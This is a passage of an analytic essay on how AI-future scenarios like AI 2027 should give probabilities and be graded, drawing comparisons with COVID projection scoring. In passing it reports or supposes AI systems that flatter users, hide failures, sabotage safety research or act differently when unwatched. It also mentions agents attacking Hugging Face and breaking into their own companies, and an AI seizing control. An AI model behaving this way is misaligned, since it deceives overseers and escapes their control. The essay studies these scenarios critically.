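Forecasts by AI company employees can add to the confusion. In November 2026, People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reported an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Anthropic's models. Lin said he had "timelines of something like 1.3 years" for broadly superhuman AI, which would mean the end of 2027. He made clear that this was a personal forecast. He put the risk of human extinction at about 20%, but his date for superhuman AI could be a median or a modal year. The headline applied the 2027 date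 to permanent unemployment, which Lin expected to come in stages, with people first moving from automated jobs into other work.

### The case for leaving numbers out

Some scenario writers, including the Centre for Future Generations and the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, decline to say how likely their scenarios are. One reason is that the numbers would be spurious. There are no past arrivals of AGI to count, so an 18% chance of it in 2027 looks like a measurement but is a judgement. The large shifts in Kokotajlo's median and the flaws that titotal found in AI 2027's timelines model both support this worry.

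Percentages can also undermine planning. An organisation studies several scenarios to prepare for more than one, but a manager who hears that one has a 60% chance may ignore the others. For officials choosing a policy, as for Schroeder's governor, an outsider's probability may only be a guess about what they themselves will decide.

Planners often don't need probabilities. In the six rounds where the hub compared two options under two assumptions about an uncertainty, the same option was better under both. Even when the better option depends on the assumption, a rough probability may be enough. Suppose a safety law does 10 units of good if powerful AI arrives early and 5 units of harm if it arrives late. The law does more good than harm on average if the chance of early arrival is above one third, since 10 × ⅓ equals 5 × ⅔. Two people who put that chance at 40% and 80% would therefore both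 have reason to support the law.

The best argument for giving a probability is that readers will otherwise supply their own, and the experiments on vivid detail suggest that they will guess too high. Authors who refuse to give numbers have also already judged likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, discarded combinations that it thought implausible before it wrote its stories.

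Some decisions require at least a rough probability. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord fears that government ministers will treat uncertainty about AI the same way, choosing whichever credible date suits them. If the experts say only that an eruption is "plausible", they make it easier for the mayor to do nothing.

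A probability can be stated without false precision. The British risk register gives a likelihood of 5–25% for a pandemic, and Ord's 80% interval covers 97 years, which is too wide to look like a measurement. His 20% chance for the next five years is still a judgement, and someone equally well informed might say 10% or 40%. But a range of 10–40% would still be useful to anyone whose decision changes at 5% or at 50%, because all of it lies between those thresholds.

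The planners seem right about sets of scenarios meant to compare policies or test whether an organisation could cope, where numbers add little and may distract. Their argument doesn't apply to a dated scenario whose authors say it is among the most likely paths, because that is a claim about probability without a number, as are "we expect" and "a strong chance". An author who can't say even roughly how likely a year is has no good reason to put it in the title.

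### A statement for the front page

The statement below uses this section's invented numbers and accompanies a story that covers 32 months from January 2026. It belongs above the story, in the same size type, because few readers will look for it in a footnote. It starts with the chance of the outcome by each of two dates, since a journalist may quote only one sentence.

> We think there is about a one in four chance that AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company by the end of 2027, and about an even chance by the end of 2029. We set our story in 2027 because we think it is the most likely year, but it has only an 18% chance. Our full forecast, made on 1 January 2026, is 8% for 2026, 18% for 2027, 34% for 2028 to 2030, and 40% for later or never. It allows for pauses, new laws and other delays. These numbers are our own judgement, and well-informed people disagree with them. If AI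 does take over all the coding, we see about a 33% chance that the story's five main events will follow, and a 53% chance that things will end as they do in the story, by this route or another. We have about a 6% chance of being right about both the year and the five events. We left out wars, market crashes and other upheavals because we could not tell which to include, but we think there is a 62% chance of at least one before the story ends in August 2028.

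## How can a scenario's outcome be scored fairly?

Suppose an author gives a 60% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI down before the end of 2028. If nobody does, she sees a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by then. (This is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that fully automates coding at the leading AI company.) If somebody does, she puts the chance at 10%. Her overall forecast is therefore 34%:

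(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34

Governments then do slow AI down, and 2028 ends without an Automated Coder. A fair grader has to check whether the condition held, whether the conditional claim that applied was right, and whether the overall forecast was right. The table gives each a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25.

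| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows AI down | 60% | Governments did | 0.36 |
| Automated Coder by the end of 2028 without a slowdown | 50% | Nobody can say | Void |
| Automated Coder by the end of 2028 with a slowdown | 10% | It didn't arrive | 0.01 |
| Automated Coder by the end of 2028, all things considered | 34% | It didn't arrive | 0.12 |

Her worst score is for the condition, because she gave a slowdown only a 40% chance. A critic could fairly say that she misjudged governments, though a single event with those odds is weak evidence of that. The missed milestone is not evidence that she overestimated the technology.

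Voiding the 50% claim is fair, but it means a grader can't judge how reasonable the claim was. If she had written 99% instead, her scores for the condition and the 10% claim would have been the same. Her overall forecast would have been 63%, with a Brier score of 0.40, so the grader would see that something had gone wrong. But the grader still couldn't tell that the 99% was rash, because nobody saw 2028 without a slowdown.

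The claims that aren't voided may also be a biased sample, because governments are probably more likely to intervene when AI is advancing fast. Suppose she meant the 50% as the chance of an Automated Coder if everybody left AI alone, however fast it was advancing. The years in which people do leave AI alone will tend to be years of slow progress, so her claims will look too bold in the only cases anyone can score.

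If her numbers came from a model, she can recover some of the lost information by rerunning it with the real inputs, such as the computing power that companies actually used during the slowdown. If the model still produces an Automated Coder for 2028, it was probably too fast, and her 50% claim becomes doubtful, though it remains void. If it doesn't, the model has passed one test. She has to use the original code, since anyone who knows the outcome can adjust a model until it fits. An author who has only a story can't run this check.

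### How did the COVID hub score its projections?

A conditional projection can miss because the scenario was unlike reality or because the model was bad, and the size of the miss doesn't show which. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had nearly 1.8 million projections to evaluate, all of them conditional. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the assumptions separately from the models.

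They scored the assumptions by checking whether each factor's real value fell between the high and low values in the scenarios. The 14 public rounds could include up to 28 factors, and usable data existed for 19. For some of the others, such as compliance with distancing rules, nobody could find records detailed enough to check. Of the 19 factors with data, 14 fell within the scenarios' range.

They then selected the parts of each projection that could fairly test the models. If an unanticipated variant came to cause more than half of American infections during a round, they excluded the rest of that round. This happened in half the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and removed 79 of 400 weeks. (Another round was never released publicly because Omicron appeared first.) From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what happened. That left 31%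 of the original material, counting each week of each scenario once.

Even on this favourable selection, the models were overconfident. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but a typical single model's did so only about 40% of the time. Combining the models in the hub raised this to about 79%, which is much better but still short of 95%.

Howerton and colleagues also compared the projections with simpler alternatives, using a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges. The hub's projections scored 39% better for hospital admissions and 58% better for deaths than a model that assumed current levels would continue. They scored worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which used much newer data, and for deaths their score was about twice as bad. When admissions, cases or deaths were rising, the middle projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

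An accurate projection doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was good. If the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to reality were the best tests, they should also have given the most accurate projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

An unmet condition can also make a miss look smaller than it was. The hub's seventh round badly underestimated the Delta wave, and the actual vaccination rate was higher than both rates in its scenarios. More vaccination should have meant fewer cases, so correcting that assumption would presumably have lowered the projections and widened the gap. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with observed data would be a better test than scoring only selected weeks.

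The evaluators admit that choosing afterwards which weeks to score can "tip the scales" towards the hub, since ordinary forecasters never got to submit four versions and keep the closest. Many of the evaluators had also worked on the hub. But they explained their exclusions and published the scores for the excluded weeks too, so readers can see how much the selection mattered.

### The first grades for AI 2027

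AI 2027 gives few probabilities for its dated events, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for most of them. Graders have instead compared the pace of real events with the scenario's timeline. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario and called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated". The August predictions were made only about four months ahead, so events that came true at the end of September had taken roughly a quarter longer than predicted.

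The authors graded themselves in February 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a score of 1 means that something progressed at the predicted speed, and 0.5 means half that speed. Their headline figure was about 0.65. Three of the items show how much it conceals:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
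| The leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best SWE-bench score was already 72% at the start, so it had risen by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion, instead of the predicted two or so. An average of such different results depends heavily on what the grader counts as one item.

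The AI Futures Project had 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The mean score across all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. The project preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gave the 65%. The reason was sensible, and the project chose the less flattering number. But it explained the choice in a footnote to the grading, and a critic who wanted a higher or lower score could have argued for different categories.

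One item has two grades because of a mistake in a graph. The time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown by the mistaken curve they had drawn and shared. In *tdko's shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, one of the authors apologised for the curve, which he described as a simplified version of the model, and said it was reasonable to judge them on it.

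He was right to accept that. Readers had seen the curve and few had run the model, so 0.66 is the fair score for the published prediction. The score of 1.04 is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model. Reporting only one score would mislead one of these groups.

The score for another item depended on an uncertain starting point. The authors had predicted that AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By February they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, partly because a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the story. So this item may have scored badly even if AI improved a good deal over the year, because the speed-up started lower than the authors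 had thought.

A pace below 1 also doesn't show that the forecasts were too early, because the story was set in the year the authors thought most likely, and both lead forecasters had later medians. We can date AGI in the story to mid-2027, which is 27 months after publication, and place Daniel Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 (39 months) and Eli Lifland's at mid-2031 (75 months). At a steady pace, Kokotajlo's median implies progress at about 69% of the story's speed, and Lifland's implies about 36%. A grade of 65–75% is therefore close to the pace Kokotajlo's median implied and much higher than the pace Lifland's implied.

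### How harshly did the authors grade themselves?

The authors seem to have graded their numerical predictions honestly. Their verbal predictions are harder to assess because most of the verdicts are phrases such as "seems correct" and "seems fairly accurate". They said that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. They also admitted that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, not the three to nine months in the story. A reader replied that the authors hadn't named the leading company, and wondered how they could grade the claim at all.

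AI 2027's self-grading left one item open. The scenario depicts no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote exempts behaviour that users prompted, but Grok's was partly prompted and partly spontaneous. An outside grader might well have counted this as a miss.

Readers also disagreed with the authors about what the story had predicted. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader thought the story had models learning continually by the end of 2025, and an author replied that this happens in early 2027. Another reader pointed out that people had to scroll through the story and watch a side panel to learn when the fictional models appeared. Even an honest author can't settle such disputes fairly after the event.

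Other forecasts share this problem with AI 2027. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed ten of her own predictions five months early. She had hastily concluded that she was wrong to say AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Later grades

In April 2026 an AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to AI 2027's authors posted *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) on LessWrong. He divides the scenario into 53 predictions and rates 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. He adds up the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51%. Without the 22 predictions that are emerging or not yet testable, the score would be 27 of 31, or 87%.

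"On track" is a weak category because it gives a prediction credit before its deadline. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a similar exercise on Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays about AGI, marks such claims "open" or "pending". It also does not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because the figures were well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch.

Every prediction in the Hamburg tracker has a page with evidence on both sides and a statement of what would change its status. AI agents collect the evidence, and the author approves each change himself. But he partly calibrates his statuses against the AI Futures Project's grades, so his agreement with them isn't fully independent, and he says he wants to create a sense of urgency.

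His most interesting finding is that dangers have arrived earlier than the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. In the scenario, AI gains comparable hacking skill about a year later, in early 2027. Most of the predictions about general capabilities were running behind. An average over all 53 predictions would hide this pattern, which matters a great deal to a government deciding what to prepare for first.

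The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. This range isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the two grades cover different predictions. The project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The scenario's two predictions about research speed were each compared with a separate estimate of the real speed-up, whereas the earlier grade used a single estimate for both. Nobody can tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress unless the grades are calculated on a fixed list of predictions.

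Dropping old items may make sense for estimating the current speed of AI, but not for judging the scenario, because a prediction that failed in 2025 should still count against it. The authors were doing both. Kokotajlo used the new grade to adjust his forecast, moving full automation of coding one month earlier than his model's estimate.

Their worst miss in August was on a survey measure of how much the public worried about AI. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed far more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but people seldom look for a better measure when the existing one supports their prediction.

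By November, the verdict on AI 2027 depended almost entirely on which measure was used. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. In August, AI's effect on research speed had been among the scenario's weakest items.

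If the estimate is right, Lifland and colleagues' own recent forecasts were badly wrong in the other direction. The most aggressive model they had used in August gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, which would give it a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. They reported this figure themselves and listed possible reasons for the error.

It is too early to treat either result as final. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. Outsiders therefore can't check the number that changed the scenario's result from behind schedule to ahead of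 it.

Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion that same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures from inside OpenAI, he estimated that AI can complete real research tasks with 80% reliability only when they would take a person about 16 minutes or less. The AI 2027 curve predicts that AI can by now complete tasks that would take a person several months, so he says it overestimates the length of real-world tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100.

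Naam concedes that the prediction was about lengths on METR's kind of task, and that it came with a warning about the gap between those tasks and real work. His figure therefore can't refute a prediction about METR's tests, but it counts heavily against anyone who used the curve to say what AI could do in an office. Change over time matters as well as the level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varies by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one type of code.

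Some graders have compared forecasters with each other instead of with events, but a forecast isn't right just because other forecasters move toward it. FutureSearch, a company that helped produce the AI 2027 timelines forecast, originally gave 2032 as its date for AI better than the best engineers at a leading company. In its review a year later, it noted that the other forecasters had moved closer to that date during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier again, and by November 2026 they expected a more advanced milestone, AI that could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027.

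### Compared with whom?

A pace of 70–90% is hard to judge without knowing how well other forecasters did. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI did the review with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organiser, AI Digest, so the review too was only partly independent.

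| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, so AI 2027's errors on both were common among people who expected fast AI progress. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, while AI 2027 was close. This comparison slightly favors AI 2027, because the survey gave respondents an outdated revenue figure, from August 2024, as a starting point. Epoch AI estimates that even if they had started from an up-to-date figure and assumed two- to threefold annual growth, they would have forecast no more than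 about $19 billion.

The survey also asked for probabilities, which allow proper scores. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for the autonomy of its models and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

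A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks. AI could still persuade people, but the company had stopped reporting that ability, so this case differs from a prediction voided because its condition failed. An author who relies on a company's own measure lets the company cancel the prediction by dropping the measure.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts over a longer period of 18 months. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and AI experts had underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. If he is right, a scenario that ran somewhat too fast may still have been closer than most alternatives. Todd also scored his own forecasts, though he rated them unfavorably.

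### What can be scored in a takeover story?

Suppose a scenario author gives a 20% chance that AI seizes control by 2035, and a sceptic gives 1%. If AI does seize control, nobody will be in a position to score the forecasts. If people are still in charge in 2035, the sceptic will have done only slightly better, because the author gave that outcome an 80% chance and the sceptic 99%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

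Graders can score the earlier part of the story without waiting until 2035. In AI 2027, AI systems become good at hacking, flatter their users, hide failures and sabotage safety research, and a foreign government steals a model. All of these events leave evidence that people can find. The ones worth scoring are those on which the author and the sceptic disagree. Suppose the author gives a 60% chance that by 2028 an outside evaluator will document a commercial model pursuing the same hidden goal across many unrelated tasks, and the sceptic gives 10%. If it happens, the result favours the author by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1.

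Boaz Barak's view that models misbehave mainly in ways connected to their task would make a good rival to a story like Sable's, which depends on a model having a goal of its own. The definitions have to be strict. Otherwise, one person will grade the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an escape, and another will grade it as cheating on a test.

A prediction that a model will be aligned is harder to score than a prediction that it will misbehave. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* complained that one can rigorously grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but not statements about whether a model shared its makers' aims. The reader wrote that nobody can mark "the model was aligned" as true or false until something goes wrong, and then only as false. The reader hoped that research into the inner workings of models would eventually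 supply a measure. Until it does, an author can predict the results of particular tests, such as how often a model sabotages a task when it believes nobody is watching, though a low rate could mean that the model had recognised the test.

A high score on a scenario's early steps doesn't show that its ending is right. An author could be right about hacking, theft and flattery but wrong that any of them leads to a takeover, just as some of the hub's projections were accurate even though their assumptions didn't hold. The grader should publish the score for the early steps and leave the ending unscored.

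### A scoring protocol

An author could publish the following rules with a scenario, filled in with names and dates.

1. We have stored a dated copy of the story, its graphs and any computer code with an outside archive. If they disagree, graders will use the version on the front page and report the other beside it.
2. Our table of claims gives each one a probability, a deadline, a source for the result and the value on the day we published. Anything in the story that isn't in the table is illustration, and we will claim no credit for it.
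3. For every conditional claim, the table also gives the chance that the condition holds, a projection for the case in which it fails, and our overall forecast. A named outsider will decide whether the condition held.
4. If a source stops publishing a measure, graders will use the substitute listed in the table. If there is none, the claim is void. Every report of our scores will state how many claims are void and why.
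5. We have sorted the claims into groups and fixed their weights. Graders will publish the average by group and the average by claim.
6. Graders will score two rivals on the same claims, a simple continuation of past trends and a named critic who has filled in the table with their own probabilities.
7. Grading takes place every January until the last deadline. No claim leaves the table. New claims go into a separate table with its own score.
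8. Someone who had no part in the scenario will do the grading and publish it before we comment. Where the evidence is secret, the grade is provisional and stays out of the averages.
9. If a model produced any of our numbers, the grader will rerun the stored code with the real inputs and publish the result next to the original score. The rerun won't replace that score.

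## Where does the comparison with COVID fail?

An author who borrows scoring rules from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub assumes that warning people about AI is similar enough to warning them about an epidemic for the rules to apply. Writers have compared the two since 2020, mostly to argue about whether anyone will listen in time.

### What writers have inferred from COVID

In her 2020 essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna infers from COVID that a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years, may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. A slow takeoff would give institutions the chance to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. COVID offered the same chances, she argues, and most institutions wasted them. Governments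 had already dealt with SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, yet people were still dismissing it as flu in March 2020. A later review under the essay was a little more hopeful, because governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book. Before COVID, biosecurity experts had worried about gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more dangerous. Nobody knows whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility was reason enough to ban the riskiest research. In August 2025 that research was still largely unrestricted. They infer that a disaster helps only if people have prepared to respond to it, so nobody should wait for one.

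The comparison reached a mass audience in February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to recall February 2020 and said AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". Shumer, who runs an AI company, advised people to prepare their careers and savings early. He said "we're not making predictions" on the grounds that AI had already taken over the technical part of his own job. But in the same paragraph he warned readers that they were next, which is a prediction, and he gave no probability for it.

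Shumer's critics mostly attacked the comparison. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, answered that AI is an opportunity to seize, unlike an epidemic that people have to wait out. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out that COVID spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation and liability rules. The Cannon Online complained that Shumer's essay sounded like the viral COVID essays of early 2020, which is a weak objection because life did change that year.

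The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* draws a lesson nearly opposite to Krakovna's. It argues that COVID showed how institutions reward overconfidence, and that discussions of AI oversight are repeating the pattern. Both lessons could be true, since a government can react too late and then too confidently, but neither gives us a way to judge a scenario that doesn't come true.

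### The mechanism

Epidemic modellers study a process that has been observed many times. In the simplest models, people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered at rates set by a few numbers. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and begins to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, where R0 is the average number of people each case infects when no one is immune. With an R0 of 2.6, that share is about 62%.

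An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would also depend on a number like R0. In AI 2027's accelerating model, that number was 10%, the amount by which each doubling time was shorter than the last. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the tenth would take over ten months and progress would keep slowing. Epidemiologists can estimate R0 from past outbreaks, but nobody has seen a full intelligence explosion from which to estimate its equivalent. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's research suggests that part of the feedback exists, but it doesn't show how far the feedback will go, and nobody has observed an AI takeover.

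Knowing that infected people infect others didn't make COVID easy to predict. Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models* points out that the same pathogen can behave differently in different settings. But when the hub's projections missed the Delta wave, its modellers could look for a missing assumption without doubting the basic mechanism. When an AI scenario fails, the assumed mechanism itself may be wrong. Nguyen's demand that modellers discuss the chance that their model is wrong therefore matters even more for AI. An author's claim that an AI scenario failed only because a condition didn't hold also deserves less trust than the same claim about COVID.

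### The count

Many countries published COVID deaths at least weekly. Officials disagreed about which deaths to include, but a projection of 4,000 deaths a day was plainly too high when the count stayed far below it.

People disagree about whether AI's largest milestones have happened. In July 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive believed AI had surpassed humans. An expert replied that the attack on Hugging Face didn't prove it. But according to Antena 3's *Sam Altman recunoaște că a estimat greșit ritmul*, Altman has admitted that he and others overestimated how quickly AI would change the economy. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to transform many more software companies than it did, but customers kept buying the products they already used. These views are compatible because the first is about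 AI's ability and the second is about its adoption. A scenario that says only that AI "transforms everything" could therefore be early by one measure and late by the other.

AI progress is also hard for outsiders to see. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the public to spectators beside a racetrack who can't tell a car doing 150 miles an hour from one doing 400.

With AI, there may never be a day when everyone learns who was right. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read calls deindustrialisation a better parallel than COVID. It took decades, and its clearest effects were social and political, so anyone watching only the main economic statistics might have missed them. If he is right, scenario authors have even more reason to choose their measures in advance and to include some unrelated to benchmarks or revenue.

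AI risk scenarios mostly can't be tested by comparing countries, as COVID projections could. Schroeder could test a projection for a locked-down America against Germany, and critics could test Imperial's kind of model against Sweden. But a handful of companies lead AI development, and they use similar methods and watch each other closely. If they all slow down together, there will be no other leading company to show what would have happened otherwise.

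### The authors' purposes

British officials asked for many of the COVID scenarios, and the American hub designed its own for public health agencies. Many AI scenarios, by contrast, come from people who also campaign for a policy. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote their book "to raise an alarm" and to encourage immediate action. The AI Futures Project followed its scenario with a recommended plan, and Shumer sells AI products.

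The contrast is only partial, because Ferguson's team was advising as well as projecting. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) quotes Report 9's recommendation that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Campaigning also doesn't make a forecast wrong, since someone who expects a disaster has good reason to campaign against it.

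Advocates who write AI risk scenarios choose which questions to answer, whereas SPI-M-O's modellers struggled with too many detailed requests from government. The modellers could fairly say that a minister had wanted some strange scenario, an excuse that isn't available to an AI author who picks an implausible condition. Collins and Mandel's proposal to keep the forecast separate from the advice applies to both fields, but it is more urgent when one person offers both unasked.

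### Forecasts with no survivors

COVID forecasters could predict too many deaths or too few, and people survived to notice either mistake. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasters who said it was unlikely. Any record that survives is therefore misleading, and the Brier score no longer rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Suppose the true chance of extinction by some date is 20%. One forecaster says 20% and another says 0%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

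| Forecast | If someone could grade every outcome | If people grade only when they survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

The honest forecaster does better in the first column and worse in the second. In practice, graders can only observe the scores in the second column, where a forecaster does best by saying 0% whatever the true chance. Graders who compare people's records on extinction will therefore favour complacent forecasters.

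This excuses authors only when the outcome they predict would leave nobody able to check it. Predictions of job losses, hacking or a stolen model can be checked, as can most of the failures in Barak's "hot mess". The advice to grade a story's early steps still applies.

We can count less on learning from a smaller disaster first with AI than with COVID. Governments had experience with SARS before COVID and with the original virus before Omicron. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", so any disaster we survive will probably come from much weaker AI and may teach people the wrong lesson. Their argument follows from their view that a hostile superintelligence would win almost at once, and a reader who doubts that view can expect more chances to learn.

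### Warnings that speed up what they describe

Models can change what they model. Van Basshuysen and colleagues identify three ways Report 9 may have changed the epidemic: through the scientific advisers, the government and the public.

This account of the advisers comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. At first SAGE listed measures that would serve various goals without saying which goal to pursue. By 9 March 2020 it had endorsed the goal of slowing the epidemic but left the choice of measures open. On 18 March it made a single recommendation, to close schools at once. Two days earlier its members had discussed Report 9 for the first time, including a graph in which the need for intensive-care beds rose far above the supply. The timing suggests that the graph influenced them, but doesn't prove it.

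The government changed its strategy on 16 March, straight after Report 9 came out.

The effect on the public is the most speculative. A German rule let a household meet one other person at a time, so someone could obey it by seeing a different friend every night or by always seeing the same one. Seeing different friends spread far more infection. A frightening graph might persuade people to keep to one friend, which would change how well distancing works, one of the numbers that Ferguson's model depends on most.

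Van Basshuysen and colleagues stress that Report 9's effect on policy changed which of its projections came closest to reality, but didn't make any of them false. The public's reactions could make the projections less accurate, because Report 9 didn't allow for people changing their behaviour spontaneously. But the researchers argue that accuracy isn't the only thing that makes a model useful. They compare the modellers to a doctor who warns a smoker that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he quits, and who isn't called incompetent when he quits and survives.

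In an epidemic, people who take a warning seriously nearly always act to reduce infections, because hardly anyone wants more of them. The main exception comes later, when people disbelieve the next warning. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think that controversy over Imperial's projections may have made the British government more reluctant to lock down again in autumn 2020.

People who read a warning about AI also learn how powerful AI could become, and some will want that power. A reader can accept the half of AI 2027 in which the leading company gains an enormous advantage, reject the half in which it loses control of its AI, and might naturally conclude that the right response is to race harder. People who believed COVID would spread but doubted it was dangerous had no similar reason to want more of it.

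Shumer's advice shows the same effect on a small scale. People who warned about COVID told others to avoid the virus, but he tells readers to pay $20 a month for AI and practise using it for an hour a day. His essay had 75 million views on X, according to Read. If even 1% of those views led to a year's subscription, AI companies would gain $180 million. That is less than 1% of the annualised revenue of three of them at the end of 2025, so the essay probably didn't speed up AI much, but readers who followed its advice would still hasten what it warned about.

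The public evidence on how officials and companies have used AI scenarios is thin and mixed. Vice President Vance mentioned AI 2027, but that doesn't show it changed any decision. Chilson and Frazier write that fear of AI is pressuring legislators to restrict it, though they name no law that resulted. By contrast, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark may be half a joke and isn't about any particular scenario, but it suggests that someone can accept a warning and still build the technology.

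The training pauses of 2026 are better evidence that companies sometimes slow down, but those pauses followed real break-ins by the companies' own agents. Even a real disaster might not slow the companies down. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then demanding permission to rush ahead and build better defences.

A scenario's effect may also depend on when it appears. *Making pandemics big* (Rhodes and Lancaster, 2022) studied how estimates of COVID's doubling time came to influence policy, and concluded that an estimate's timing mattered at least as much as its fit to the data. The same AI scenario might therefore encourage a treaty when relations between the United States and China are improving, but an arms race during a crisis.

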